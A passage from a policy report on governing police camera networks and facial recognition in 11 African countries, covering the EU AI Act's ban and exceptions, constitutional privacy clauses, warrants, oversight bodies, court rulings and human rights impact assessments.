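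- searching for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- finding or identifying a suspect or convicted offender, if the offence is on a list annexed to the Act and carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned.

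A member state that wants to use the exceptions must pass its own law, and it may choose a narrower version or keep the complete ban. Sweden chose to use them through a law due to take effect on 1 July 2026, according to the Swedish parliament's notice *Police may use AI for real-time facial recognition*. The law came amid gang violence in which 23 bystanders had died in shootings over three years, according to Biometric Update's *Sweden authorizes police use of live facial recognition*.

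Suppose the Stockholm police believe that a murder suspect will pass through the central station this weekend. Under the Act and the Swedish law, the search would go roughly like this:

1. Before using the system for the first time, the police assess its effect on fundamental rights and register it in an EU database.
2. They apply to a prosecutor or court for a permit that limits the search to one person, one area and a fixed period. In an emergency they may start first and apply within 24 hours. If the answer is no, they must stop at once and delete everything they collected.
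3. The software looks for the suspect and nobody else.
4. If it raises an alert, two trained people separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, a rule that the Future of Privacy Forum explains in *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The police may not arrest someone on the software's output alone.
5. The police notify the national privacy regulator and the authority that supervises AI products. Annual figures on permits go to the European Commission, which publishes a summary.

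Article 5 also contains two bans that have no such procedure and would suit a camera law well. It prohibits building a facial recognition database by indiscriminately collecting faces from the internet or CCTV footage. It also prohibits using biometric data to infer a person's political opinions, race, religion or sexual orientation, although the Act still lets police label and filter images they have lawfully acquired.

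However, Article 5 has large gaps as a model for Lagos or Kampala. Its ban on live matching covers faces and other bodily features, but not number plates. It covers police work, so a shopping centre that scans faces for itself falls under different, looser rules. Most importantly, it does not cover recorded footage. *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act*, a guide from the European digital rights network EDRi, notes that police can still legally search such footage, subject to extra procedures. The guide expected those procedures to apply from about mid-2026. They belong to the Act's chapter on "high-risk" systems, and the AI Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed that chapter's obligations for biometrics and policing to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. White & Case list no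 change to the ban on live matching.

If the parliament of Uganda or Zimbabwe copied the ban on live matching word for word, the ban would not cover identifying protesters after the event, a practice Wakabi describes there.

Critics within Europe also think the exceptions are too loose. An article on the legal site Verfassungsblog calls them vague and the safeguards insufficient. The Future of Privacy Forum expects practice to differ between countries, because each country's criminal law determines which offences reach the four-year threshold. National security exemptions are another weakness. Biometric Update's *All eyes on AI Act exemptions* describes an investigation which found that France had led several governments, including Sweden's, in a campaign for exemptions that could allow biometric surveillance of political protests. In Uganda, where officials already use vague national security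 laws to justify constant monitoring, a similar exemption could make the rest of the statute ineffective.

Under the Act's *Article 99 Penalties*, a banned practice can draw a fine of up to €35 million or, for a company, up to 7% of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. But artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* lets each member state decide how far to fine public authorities. The ban on live matching mainly targets the police, so the people most likely to break it may face no fine.

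The EU ban is useful as an example of drafting, but there is almost no evidence yet of how well it works. It has applied since 2 February 2025, but in May 2026 the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) noted that the rules on enforcement would start only on 2 August 2026 and that governments were still choosing the authorities to apply them. Member states told the Commission that they lacked the practical experience to judge the bans. A separate post in the Future of Privacy Forum's series treats the bans as enforceable a year earlier, from August 2025, but found that no regulator had announced any action a year after the bans took effect.

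### The law in the 11 countries

In 2023, DFRLab warned of a gap between the surveillance tools African governments were adopting and the rules to govern them. The IDS researchers found that almost all of the 11 countries still lack dedicated legislation, but Biometric Update does not name the exceptions or give details for each country.

Without a dedicated statute, a person who objects to the cameras has to rely on the national constitution and, where one exists, a data protection act. The African Charter offers little help because it contains no express right to privacy. According to Mutuma, the drafters removed it in the name of communitarian African values. The table gives the main privacy provision in each constitution and the conditions under which the state may limit it.

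| Country and constitution | What it protects | When the state may limit the right |
|---|---|---|
| Algeria (2020) | Private life, honour and personal data | By law, for reasons that include public order and security |
| Egypt (2014) | Private life | By law, if the essence of the right survives |
| Kenya (2010) | Privacy, including information about private affairs | By law, if reasonable and justifiable in an open and democratic society |
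| Mauritius (1968) | Privacy of the home and other property; freedom from personal searches | By law, for aims that include defence, public safety and public order |
| Mozambique (2004) | Privacy, honour and public image | By law, to safeguard other constitutional rights or interests |
| Nigeria (1999) | Privacy of citizens, their homes and their communications | By a law reasonably justifiable in a democratic society, for aims that include defence and public safety |
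| Rwanda (2003, revised 2015 and 2023) | Privacy of the person, family, home and correspondence | In ways consistent with the law |
| Senegal (2001) | The home and correspondence | By law |
| Uganda (1995) | Privacy of the home, communications and other property; freedom from unlawful searches | In the public interest, if justifiable in a free and democratic society |
| Zambia (1991, as amended) | Privacy of the home and other property; freedom from personal searches | By law, for aims that include defence, public safety and public order |
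| Zimbabwe (2013) | Privacy, including the person, home and communications | By a general law that is fair, reasonable and necessary in a democratic society |

Seven of these constitutions protect privacy in broad terms. Those of Mauritius, Senegal, Uganda and Zambia protect it mainly in relation to homes, belongings, searches and communications. Someone challenging the use of a camera on a Lusaka street would first have to persuade a judge to interpret Zambia's provision broadly. Mauritius has one of the narrowest provisions but by far the highest known surveillance spending per resident.

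Roberts (2021) wrote in *Surveillance laws are failing to protect privacy rights* that constitutions, treaties and domestic law protect privacy well on paper throughout Africa. Mutuma's figure suggests weaker protection, with almost half of African states recognising the right in their constitutions. The two may be counting different things, since a guarantee for letters and telephone calls can be counted as a privacy right. Roberts's description fits phone interception, the main subject of the 2021 study, better than it fits street cameras.

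The security exceptions are broad, but few of them give governments unlimited discretion. In Kenya, Nigeria, Uganda and Zimbabwe, a government that invokes security must still justify the limit by the standards of a democratic society, a test similar to necessity and proportionality. Rwanda's privacy clause requires only that an interference be consistent with the law. A new camera statute there could therefore legalise a doubtful practice almost at once, unless the courts insisted on the constitution's more general conditions for restricting rights.

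Kenya shows how current legislation can fail to address cameras and facial recognition. It has no dedicated AI law and relies on the Data Protection Act of 2019, according to the International Science Council (2026). *Outpaced by Its Own Ambition*, published by CIPESA, which Wakabi directs, adds that the existing laws were not designed for risks such as automated decisions and algorithmic discrimination. An Artificial Intelligence Bill is under discussion in 2026, but CIPESA reports significant concerns that it would lead to over-regulation and censorship. An AI law is also a poor substitute for a camera law, because it could set standards for the matching software without settling who may install a camera, how a person gets on a watchlist or whether police may film a march.

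### Whether a law would legitimise the cameras

Bulelani Jili, an assistant professor at Georgetown University, warns that introducing laws could itself be dangerous, according to CMS, because governments often legitimise surveillance through legislation that criminalises ordinary citizens. On this view, passing a statute does not solve the hard problem of balancing security against civil liberties once the technology has become part of a society's institutions.

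A camera law could do damage by giving surveillance systems the legal basis they now lack. A lawyer who challenges them would then have to prove that the surveillance is unnecessary or disproportionate, usually without access to the facts.

The second weakness is that a law restricting facial recognition to "serious crime" is only as narrow as the government's definition of crime in its criminal code. A 2023 press release from the Institute of Development Studies described the case of Solomon Akuma, a Nigerian pharmacist arrested in April 2020 over a social media post that allegedly criticised the president. Akuma was detained for three months without trial and then faced charges that included terrorism and sedition. Terrorism is on the EU's list of serious offences. If Nigeria had adopted the EU exceptions as they stand, police who brought such a charge would have had grounds to ask a judge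 to approve a live search for Akuma's face, and only a sceptical judge would have stopped them.

South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act is meant to safeguard privacy. But Kwet reports that Collen Weapond, a leading member of the body that enforces it, concluded in a preliminary assessment that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in public places. Weapond added that cameras that protect people's safety serve the legitimate interest of the people they record. On that reading, the Act permits mass CCTV, and camera companies can cite a regulator's opinion in support.

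Mutuma also unintentionally supports Jili's argument. As evidence that African states take their privacy obligations seriously, Mutuma counts at least 13 that have passed laws enabling the government to carry out electronic surveillance and intercept private conversations. Some of those laws may contain real limits, but Jili worries about laws that mainly enable interception, and counting statutes doesn't distinguish between the two.

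Biometric Update called Sweden's new law a significant expansion of biometric surveillance powers. This is correct, because the EU ban left Swedish police no lawful way to use live matching until parliament provided one. In Uganda, the same law would drastically restrict the police if they obeyed it. Whether a law legitimises surveillance or curbs it therefore depends partly on what the police were doing before. Jili's warning applies most strongly where a government has bought the cameras but not yet begun to match faces.

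### The case for abolition

If regulation can backfire, the alternative is to remove the technology. The institute came close to this position in 2023, when its press release called for abolishing rights-violating surveillance technologies and defunding mass surveillance. The 2026 recommendations are milder and would leave the cameras in place, with permitted uses, warrants and better contracts. The two positions can be reconciled, since "rights-violating" leaves room for lawful uses and the 2023 report also covered spyware. Still, the emphasis has moved from removing the systems to governing them, and the public accounts of the 2026 report do not explain why.

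Kwet makes the fullest case for bans. The Johannesburg briefing recommends that South Africa:

- abolish the control centres that cities use for surveillance;
- ban video analytics in places open to the public, perhaps with rare exceptions such as detecting a body on a railway track;
- ban networks that plug private cameras into a public system, and confine linked cameras to a single site;
- limit the density of cameras and other sensors in public;
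- publish all of the city's information and policies on the subject.

Residents would decide on any further exceptions. Kwet's main argument is that once the infrastructure is in place, a crisis or a change of city government can remove any legal limit on its use. Johannesburg officials told Kwet that they envisaged using facial recognition against undocumented people and video analytics at protests over public services, although the city was only piloting facial recognition at the time. They also admitted that they had no studies showing that the cameras reduced crime.

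The argument about time is strong. Switching on a software feature costs very little compared with building a camera network, so a future government inherits a capability that it might never have found the money or the votes to create. But a hard ban is also a dedicated law, which parliament would have to pass, the police would have to obey, and a later parliament could repeal. Kwet's version is more durable because it dismantles the network, so after repeal the government would have to buy everything again.

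Abolition is also hard to achieve because it requires dismantling existing systems. Of the five countries in the 2023 study, only Malawi had turned down the safe city packages that Chinese companies offered. A government that refuses at that stage gives up little more than a loan. Mauritius has already paid for its network, so a minister there would have to explain the waste while traffic police and detectives argued for keeping the parts they use. Kwet's proposals would also end some practices that the evidence on human rights gives little reason to end. A total ban on video analytics would stop software from counting cars at a junction, and abolishing control centres would end live monitoring, under which British and American schemes have reduced some kinds of crime.

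Critics of abolition usually reply that courts have little to enforce without a law. Mutuma holds that new legislation is not necessarily the ideal solution, but that binding law is best for enforcement. The table supports this for Mauritius and Zambia, where a judge who wanted to help a wrongly identified pedestrian would have almost no legal text to apply. If a statute limited watchlists to suspects in named offences, the judge would only have to decide whether the pedestrian was such a suspect.

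That reply is too sweeping for countries with a broad privacy right and judges willing to use it. In January 2020 Kenya's High Court ruled that the government could go ahead with a national biometric register only after enacting a comprehensive regulatory framework, because none existed. A similar challenge to Nairobi's cameras might achieve more than a weak statute would, so Kenyan campaigners have some reason not to hurry parliament into passing one.

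Governments can also ignore the law. Roberts found in 2021 that African governments either used deliberately unclear laws or disregarded them, and did so with impunity. Mutuma cites a similar account of the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001, in which the executive frequently broke surveillance law, Congress did little about it and courts rejected serious objections on technical grounds. This is a problem for both regulation and abolition, and it favours whichever rule outsiders can check most easily. Residents can see whether a camera is still on its pole, and an engineer can find out whether matching software is installed, but it is much harder to discover whether an officer had a good reason for one search among thousands. The institute's 2021 press release argued that civil society needs the capacity to monitor surveillance and hold governments to the law.

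Banning face matching in public outright and removing the software is therefore the better option for Uganda, where political use is likely and a court order may have little effect. Kenya has judges who have stopped a biometric project before, so a short list of permitted uses is more likely to be enforced there. The choice is harder in Senegal and Zambia, where the cameras are already up and there is less evidence of abuse. Those two governments would lose little from a ban on face matching that left ordinary cameras in place, because the editors consider their terrorism threat low.

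### How to tell a restraint from a licence

A practical test of any bill is to ask what the police would have to stop doing on the day it took effect. If the interior ministry cannot name anything, the bill only authorises what the police already do. The test requires honest information about current practice, which governments seldom publish, but members of parliament can ask the police chief before they vote.

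The opening clause usually shows whether a law restricts facial recognition or authorises it. If the clause reads "the police may use facial recognition where necessary for national security, public order or the prevention of crime", an officer who watches a trade union meeting can claim public order, and the union has to prove that the claim is false. If it reads "no person may use facial recognition in a public place except to search for a person described in the schedule", the officer has broken the law unless the schedule covers the people at the meeting. The second wording also deals with new technology better, since a function that nobody foresaw stays illegal until parliament adds it.

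The schedule should name offences, because governments can abuse a threshold based only on sentence length. A government can raise the maximum sentence for unauthorised assembly to five years and then use the cameras against anyone who organises a march. The EU Act guards against this by requiring both a listed offence and a maximum sentence of at least four years. Akuma's case suggests that a country with a broad terrorism law needs a further clause excluding any charge based only on speech, peaceful assembly or membership of a lawful organisation.

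Intelligence services must come under the same rules as the police. Otherwise, police officers could get information from them that the statute bars the police from collecting themselves. The law should cover recordings as well as live pictures. It should also apply to cameras already installed, and set a date by which operators must either comply or switch off facial matching. A bill that declares existing systems lawful and regulates only new ones would not affect the cameras in the IDS count.

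Laws need a rule on hardware and software to address Kwet's worry about a future crisis. A law that bans a function can require the operator to delete the software and the stored face templates, and forbid the supplier to reinstall them without a published vote in parliament. A determined government could still win that vote, but it would have to do so in public and then wait for the supplier to reinstall what was deleted.

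Technology changes faster than parliaments can pass laws. Mutuma suggests that softer rules could apply in the meantime and later become binding law. For cameras, the simplest would be a published police order that suspends face matching at demonstrations until a statute is in force. A police chief could issue or withdraw the order in a day, so it would make sense only as a short-term measure, with a date on which parliament has to vote.

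## Court authorisation and independent oversight

A judge's warrant and an inspection by an outside body prevent different abuses. The judge decides in advance whether the police may use a power against a particular person. An officer who wrongly but sincerely suspects a journalist of terrorism will probably apply for a warrant, and the judge can refuse it before any harm is done. But judges hear only the cases that the police bring, and an officer who looks up a former partner's movements will not apply. Only an inspector who visits the control room afterwards and reads the logs is likely to discover that search.

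The IDS report recommends both court authorisation and independent oversight, which Tech Digest lists separately. In the 2021 IDS study, Roberts and colleagues wanted the oversight body to see every surveillance application and approval, so that it would review the work of judges as well as police.

### How a warrant could apply to cameras that are always on

A warrant to search a house or tap a phone comes before the intrusion, but street cameras are already recording when a suspect walks past. To tap a phone, the police also usually need the telephone company, which can ask to see the warrant and count the requests. One of the few figures Roberts and colleagues give for Senegal comes from such a count: the telecoms company Orange reported that only one other country had made more requests for surveillance data than Senegal. Police who run their own cameras can search the footage without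 a company's help, so the search software should stay locked until an officer enters the number of a valid warrant.

A camera network does four things with a face or number plate, and a warrant suits some of them much better than others.

| Step | What the system does | What a judge could approve |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Stores video of everyone who passes | Very little, unless the camera is temporary and aimed at one place |
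| Live matching | Compares each passing face or plate with a watchlist | Each entry on the watchlist, with an area and an end date |
| Searching old footage | Looks for one face in stored video | Each search, with an image, a set of cameras and a period |
| Building a movement history | Joins many sightings of one person or car | The number of days and cameras that the history may cover |

A warrant makes sense for a camera that detectives put up for three weeks opposite a suspected drug dealer's house. With permanent recording, a judge has almost nothing to decide, because nobody is under suspicion and the recording has no end date. Approving it would mean approving a policy, and Parliament has to make that decision, mainly by setting where cameras may be installed and how soon operators must delete the footage.

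For live matching, the judge would approve each entry on the watchlist, which quickly becomes unmanageable as the list grows. Suppose a list has 10,000 faces, each entry expires after a month, and a judge needs 15 minutes to consider each renewal. The renewals would take 2,500 hours a month, or the full-time work of about 16 judges, who would soon be signing them without reading them.

Most of those hearings are unnecessary. If a court has already issued an arrest warrant for a fugitive, the law can let police add the fugitive's face to the watchlist without a second hearing. A senior officer can approve entries for missing people and stolen cars, and an inspector can check a sample later. The judge would then hear only the cases in which police want to follow someone they have no grounds to arrest. These cases warrant a judge's attention because activists are most likely to be among them.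 At 200 such cases a month, the work would take one judge a little over six days.

Warrants are best suited to searches of old footage, because each search is a separate event and the footage will usually still be there tomorrow. If it is due for deletion, the police can preserve it at once and apply to search it afterwards. Suppose a gunman shoots a shopkeeper in Lusaka at 9:10 p.m. and the shop's camera records his face. The police do not have a name, but the warrant can identify him by the image, and it might allow a search of the six nearest street cameras from 8:30 to 10:00 p.m. An officer who then became curious about a woman at the bus stop would need another warrant to search for her.

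A request to identify everyone who was in a certain street at a certain time is a harder case, because almost all of them will be innocent. After a series of murders, a judge could still allow a narrow version in which the software reports only faces that appear near two or more of the scenes.

Searching a person's movement history needs its own warrant, because a single query of the number-plate logs can return months of journeys. The warrant should cap the number of days covered. The system also has to add up the days across separate searches for the same person, or detectives could assemble a month of movements from thirty one-day warrants.

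Inspection then shows whether each search had a warrant. The system logs the officer, image, cameras, time and warrant number for every search, and immediately sends a copy to the overseer. Once a month, the overseer compares the log with the court's register. Any search without a matching warrant is a breach that somebody has to explain. This works only if the police and the supplier's engineers cannot edit the overseer's copy.

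### What the judge hears, and what the suspect learns

The African Commission's Declaration calls for an independent and impartial judicial authority to approve surveillance in advance, with limits on its time, manner, place and scope. The Declaration and most existing warrant rules in the 11 countries concern communications. Roberts and colleagues found in 2021 that Kenya, Nigeria and Senegal required a judge's approval, while Egypt's anti-terrorism law let prosecutors or "any other investigation authority" proceed without it.

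The three countries that required warrants had weaknesses in their rules that a camera law could easily repeat. Kenyan law required judges to test whether surveillance was necessary but did not define the test. In Senegal, the public prosecutor assessed proportionality, so the side that wanted the surveillance also judged whether it was proportionate. Nigeria authorised three agencies to intercept communications, but other agencies were also buying the technology.

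Only the police attend these hearings, so even a careful judge cannot hear from the suspect that, for example, the informant is a business rival or the photograph shows someone else. South African legislators considered a public advocate who would argue for the absent person's privacy. According to the Parliamentary Monitoring Group, G. Michalakis, a member of parliament, was concerned about leaving the idea out of a reform bill, while the justice department wanted more time to analyse it. An advocate would cost money and slow some investigations, but would also give the judge a reason to ask questions.

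Notifying suspects after the surveillance ends takes fewer resources. South Africa's current rules require the police to notify the target within 90 days of the end of an interception. A judge can postpone the notice by up to 90 days at a time, for up to two years in total. Police have a reason to describe the evidence accurately if they expect the target to read the order one day. None of the four countries discussed above had such a rule in 2021. The rule would apply fairly easily to a facial recognition search for a named person, but the police could not notify the thousands of strangers whose faces the software had also examined.

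### Testing whether an overseer is independent

According to Biometric Update, the IDS report wants oversight bodies that are "truly independent". A law can call any office independent, so the useful tests concern things that an outsider can check:

- Who appoints the head, and can a minister remove or reappoint that person? A single fixed term is safest.
- Does the office get its budget from parliament, or from a ministry it may have to criticise?
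- Can inspectors enter the control room without notice and read the search logs?
- Can the office order the police to stop, or only advise them to?
- Must it publish what it finds, including how often it found a breach?

Data protection authorities come closest to this role. The table applies some of these tests to the authorities in Kenya, Mauritius and Nigeria, based on Kenya's 2019, Mauritius's 2017 and Nigeria's 2023 data protection acts.

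| Test | Kenya | Mauritius | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of head | President, with the National Assembly's approval | Civil service appointment | President, on a minister's recommendation |
| Term | Six years, not renewable | No fixed term | Four years, renewable once |
| Entry to premises | With a court's warrant | With a magistrate's warrant | With a court's warrant |
| Binding orders | Yes | Yes | Yes |
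| Exceptions that could cover police cameras | National security or public interest | National security, defence or public security | Criminal investigations and national security |

Kenya's commissioner has the strongest formal protection because the president cannot offer a second term as a reward. Nigeria's commissioner can serve eight years, but only if the president reappoints them after four. All three authorities can issue binding orders, which matters more than the title of the office. But the exceptions in the last row are broad enough for a police force to argue that its cameras are largely outside the authority's jurisdiction. Inspectors also need a court's permission to enter the control room, while officers working there may be able to run facial recognition searches without any authorisation.

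The authorities' best-known decisions concern companies. Nigeria's commission fined Fidelity Bank in 2024 and the pay-television company MultiChoice in 2025. In 2023 Kenya's commissioner told Worldcoin, a project that scanned people's irises in return for cryptocurrency, to stop collecting data, but Worldcoin continued until the interior ministry suspended it some weeks later. This is a discouraging precedent for orders to the police, who answer to the same ministry.

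The camera disputes that reach Kenya's Office of the Data Protection Commissioner (ODPC) can be very small. In a 2025 case, the office dealt with people who wanted private CCTV cameras removed and had already complained to the police and the area chief. The cameras' owners denied spying on them. Such cases give the ODPC experience with cameras but not with police control rooms.

Kenyan judges have nevertheless required people to take complaints of this kind to the office first. The Standard's *Kenyans file lawsuits over CCTV installations without consent* describes a man who sued over a neighbour's camera that faced his house. Justice Lawrence Mugambi struck out the petition because the man should have gone to the commissioner first. If judges applied the same rule to police cameras, a timid commissioner could delay a constitutional challenge for months.

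In South Africa, which is outside the 11 countries, a regulator confronted the police. On 10 September, van Rooyen (2026) reported in *SAPS wants to deploy AI bodycams with facial recognition* that the tender for police body cameras asked for facial recognition, although no law governed it. Five days later, van Rooyen (2026) reported in *Saps bodycam tender collides with Popia's biometrics rules* the Information Regulator's view that the country's data protection act prohibits the feature by default. Collen Weapond, of the same regulator, had earlier taken a far more relaxed view of public cameras. The regulator spoke before the police had bought the equipment, when changing the specification costs little. However, a public statement is weaker than an order, and the police may argue that one of the act's exceptions applies.

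### Parliamentary scrutiny

Wakabi told CIVICUS that surveillance needs parliamentary as well as judicial scrutiny, but that parliaments rarely know how the systems operate, how the data is stored or who has access to it.

A parliament is better placed to judge the programme as a whole. It should not decide individual cases, because politicians would learn which of their rivals the police were watching, and some would use the knowledge. Each year, a committee could ask the police minister for the number of faces on the watchlist, searches made, warrants refused, false alerts and convictions. The police could explain sensitive operations in a closed session, but these totals would not help criminals, so there is little reason to keep them secret.

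Reporting on phone interception has been inadequate in Nigeria and South Africa. Roberts and colleagues found that Nigerian agencies reported annually to the attorney general but not to the public, so legislators could not tell whether the law was working. South Africa's surveillance judge reported to a parliamentary committee, but in too little detail for effective oversight.

Parliament's main power is over money. Many camera systems depend on foreign loans. Uganda's constitution, for example, requires parliament to authorise government borrowing. Members could make each instalment conditional on the previous year's figures. This would give them influence at the start and during expansion, but much less once the loan is spent.

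The Edgelands Institute (2024) describes a Seattle ordinance that requires officials to hold community meetings and get the city council's approval for surveillance technology. It also requires an inventory of the city's existing equipment and lets members of the public go to court to enforce the ordinance. City councils could not easily play the same part in Lagos or Kampala, where a national police force uses the cameras, so the national parliament would have to vote instead.

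All these arrangements can fail when the governing party has a large majority, because it can choose not to ask for the figures. Having an opposition member chair the committee helps, as does letting a minority of members demand the figures. Neither would make much difference where the opposition has few seats or its members fear arrest.

### When the executive controls the courts

The same difficulty affects judges. In an authoritarian state, the president may appoint them, promote them and cut their courts' funding. A warrant from such a judge could make surveillance worse, because police who once acted without any authority would have a signed order to show a critic's lawyer. Roberts and colleagues give this objection some support, as they found no prosecution of any state employee for illegal surveillance in the six countries they studied, including those where the law required a judge's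 approval. In Egypt, nobody had challenged surveillance law or practice in court.

The best-documented answer comes from South Africa. Stephen Sole, a journalist at the amaBhungane Centre for Investigative Journalism, discovered that the state had intercepted his calls in 2008. Sole and the centre sued. In February 2021 the country's highest court found that the interception law, known as RICA, was unconstitutional in five respects, which the Constitutional Court of South Africa's *Case CCT278/19 & CCT279/19* (2021) sets out:

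- the police never had to tell people that they had been under surveillance;
- the justice minister could choose the judge who approved interceptions, and reappoint that judge indefinitely;
- nothing made up for the fact that the judge heard only one side;
- the law lacked adequate procedures for storing, sharing and destroying the material;
- journalists and lawyers had no special protection.

The court also declared bulk interception unlawful. This meant collecting all voice and data traffic entering or leaving the country and scanning it for search terms, according to amaBhungane's *amaB wins battle against spying abuse as ConCourt declares bulk surveillance unlawful* (2021). The government relied on a broadly worded intelligence statute, but the judges found the wording ambiguous and chose the reading that best protected privacy.

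That reasoning could apply to street cameras, although the case did not concern them. A police force that matches every face in a city under a general duty to keep order also relies on vague wording to justify watching everyone. A court that followed the South African approach could require explicit legislation for such a power, without necessarily barring parliament from granting it. In March 2025 President Cyril Ramaphosa signed an amendment to the intelligence laws that provides for bulk interception, so the victory on this point may prove mainly procedural.

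The rest of the judgment took far longer to carry out than the court intended. The court gave parliament 36 months to fix RICA and set temporary rules on notification and on journalists and lawyers. Parliament passed a bill in December 2023, about two months before the deadline. The South African government had proposed a second judge to review the first judge's decisions, but according to GroundUp's *RICA bill misses the chance for real reform*, loopholes would still let the state infringe people's privacy.

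Ramaphosa did not sign the bill in time, and the temporary rules lapsed in February 2024. According to the South African Constitutional Court's judgment in *President of the Republic of South Africa v Speaker* (2025), his advisers had wrongly told him that the rules would last until the bill became law. In September the surveillance judge's term ended, nobody could lawfully appoint a successor, and applications piled up. In November Ramaphosa returned the bill to parliament, partly because he thought its notification rules were inadequate.

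The court ended the deadlock in July 2025. Under its order, the Chief Justice nominates three retired judges and the minister must appoint them for non-renewable 24-month terms. The order also restored the temporary rules and, unlike the first order, continues until new legislation takes effect, as the court's own summary, Constitutional Court of South Africa's *Case CCT 278/19* (2025), partly explains. The judges declined Ramaphosa's request for further rules on handling intercepted data, so legislation was still needed to fix that defect and the problem of one-sided hearings. Parliament's justice committee had not formally deliberated on the bill since March 2025, according to Acts Online's *Legislative Delay for Protection of State Information and RICA Amendment Bills* (2025), and a 2026 list from the Parliament of South Africa still shows the bill as returned to the National Assembly.

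The court restrained the executive, and the minister lost control over who approves interceptions. But this also left the police unable to get any interception orders for more than ten months, even against kidnappers. A camera law can avoid such a gap by keeping temporary rules in force until parliament replaces them and letting another judge step in when a post is vacant.

Kenya, one of the 11 countries, has more rulings, but the record of what followed them is less clear. In July 2025 its High Court ruled that a plan to make people register their phones' serial numbers was unlawful, according to Digital Policy Alert's *High Court of Kenya issued ruling in Katiba Institute v Communications Authority*. Justice Chacha Mwita warned that the plan could enable mass surveillance without oversight, as Sama (2025) reported in *Privacy Victory for Kenyans as Court Kills Mandatory IMEI Registration*.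 Kenyans.co.ke's *High Court Orders KBC to Delete Employees’ Biometric Data Over Privacy Breach* reported that the court also ordered the state broadcaster to destroy data from a facial recognition system that checked staff attendance. In July 2026 the court removed a state committee's power to block websites, according to ARTICLE 19's *Court Strikes Down Unconstitutional Provisions of Kenya’s Cybercrimes Amendment Act* (2026).

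These victories do not always last. In 2018 the High Court stopped a system for monitoring phones on mobile networks, but the Court of Appeal overturned the ruling two years later. In January 2020 the High Court made the national biometric register conditional on proper regulation, and the government eventually replaced the scheme with another. Judges blocked that one too, as Biometric Update's *History repeats with Kenyan High Court blocking Maisha Namba* reported, but officials were issuing the new cards in 2024.

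A criminal case may show the practical value of warrants better than the constitutional cases do. A Nairobi court acquitted David Mokaya, a university student accused of spreading misinformation, after finding that investigators had examined his devices without a valid court order, according to Capital News' *Lawyer to sue Safaricom for $1.5m after court acquits student* (2026). If judges treated unauthorised face searches the same way, detectives who wanted convictions would have a strong reason to apply for warrants.

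In 2015 the Supreme Court of Mauritius upheld compulsory fingerprinting for identity cards but ruled against keeping the prints in a central database. The government stopped using the database and kept the prints on the cards instead. That made it harder to search the whole population for a match, which is the capability that worries critics of facial recognition.

These cases come from countries where lawyers can sue the state and governments usually obey at least part of the judgment. They are good evidence for warrants in Kenya and Mauritius, but much weaker evidence for warrants in Egypt or Rwanda. Uganda's recent history fits the objection better. In January 2025 its Supreme Court ruled that military courts could not try civilians, and within months parliament passed a law restoring such trials.

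Courts under pressure sometimes rule against the executive on narrow grounds. In January 2019 Zimbabwe's High Court held that a government minister had no authority to order an internet shutdown, and it did not have to decide whether any shutdown could be justified. A camera surveillance law for such a country should therefore give judges simple factual questions, such as whether an officer entered a warrant number before searching for a face. A nervous judge can answer that without accusing the government of persecuting its opponents, but would need more courage to decide whether the search was proportionate.

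Even that modest protection depends on someone outside the police seeing the log. If the interior ministry holds the only copy, judges and opposition members of parliament will not know which searches to ask about.

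## Impact assessments and open procurement

Two of the IDS recommendations, human rights impact assessments and open procurement, apply while a government can still choose a smaller camera network or none at all, before there is a network for judges and inspectors to supervise. A human rights impact assessment is a study of whose rights the system would affect and how to avoid the harm. Open procurement means letting parliament, auditors and the public see what the government is buying, from whom and on what terms. Assessors also need this openness because they cannot judge a system whose functions are secret.

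### What an assessment contains

Public accounts of the IDS report mention its recommendation for impact assessments but do not describe what one should contain. Article 27 of the EU's AI Act lists what a public body should set out before it uses a high-risk system: how, how long and how often it will use the system, which groups of people this will affect, what harm they could suffer, how staff will supervise the system, and what happens if something goes wrong. The list does not cover whether the body needs the system at all, so an assessment of street cameras has to add that.

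Suppose the Zambian police want to add facial recognition to 500 cameras in Lusaka. An assessor would have to cover at least the following:

1. **Need.** The police describe the problem, such as robberies at bus stations, and supply figures. The assessor checks whether better lighting, patrols or ordinary cameras would deal with it.
2. **People affected.** The assessor compares the proposed sites with places where being identified could cost someone dearly, such as party offices, HIV clinics, newspapers and the squares where people hold marches.
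3. **Errors.** Engineers test the software on local faces, by night as well as by day, and estimate how many people the police would wrongly stop each week.
4. **Misuse.** The assessor works out what a hostile minister or a bribed operator could do with the system, whatever the police intend.
5. **Severity.** The assessor rates each harm by how grave it is, how many people it would reach and whether anyone could undo it. The state can refund a wrongful fine, but it cannot give back months in detention.
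6. **Changes.** The assessor recommends which functions or sites to drop, and judges whether the remaining harm is acceptable.

Impact assessments in a country like Uganda should spend the most time on misuse. No ministry will say in its application that it plans to monitor the opposition, so an assessment confined to the official purpose would miss the use of most concern in the IDS report.

### Who carries it out, and what follows from it

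Wakabi asked for independent assessments. Neither the ministry nor the vendor should choose the assessor, because both want the cameras to be bought. A human rights commission or a university team could do the work with help from engineers, for a fee that parliament sets in advance. In Egypt or Rwanda, a local researcher might face severe retaliation for an unwelcome finding. A team from abroad would be safer but would know less about where the risks are.

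The assessor should finish the impact assessment before the government signs a loan, because cancelling the project afterwards wastes money. This need not delay a project for long. In Mauritius, for example, more than two years passed between Huawei's first offer and the signing of the contracts. The operator also needs a new assessment before it adds a function or a database, since a software update can add facial recognition to an ordinary camera.

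An assessment has little effect unless the law specifies what happens when it finds serious harm. If dropping a function or moving some cameras would prevent the harm, the ministry should have to make that change. If the evidence is unclear, the police could run a short trial on volunteers. If serious harm would remain, the purchase should stop. A weaker rule would let parliament override the finding by a public vote with written reasons, but a governing party with a large majority could easily win that vote.

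CMS reports that none of the 11 governments had made a human rights risk assessment. Neither Wakabi's interview nor Biometric Update's summary of the report mentions this finding, though it fits Wakabi's complaint that governments almost always rolled out the systems without clear legal limits or public debate. The researchers could only count assessments they could find, and a ministry may have one it hasn't published. An unpublished assessment would still fall short of the recommendation, because the press text that IPS carried calls for governments to publish their assessments.

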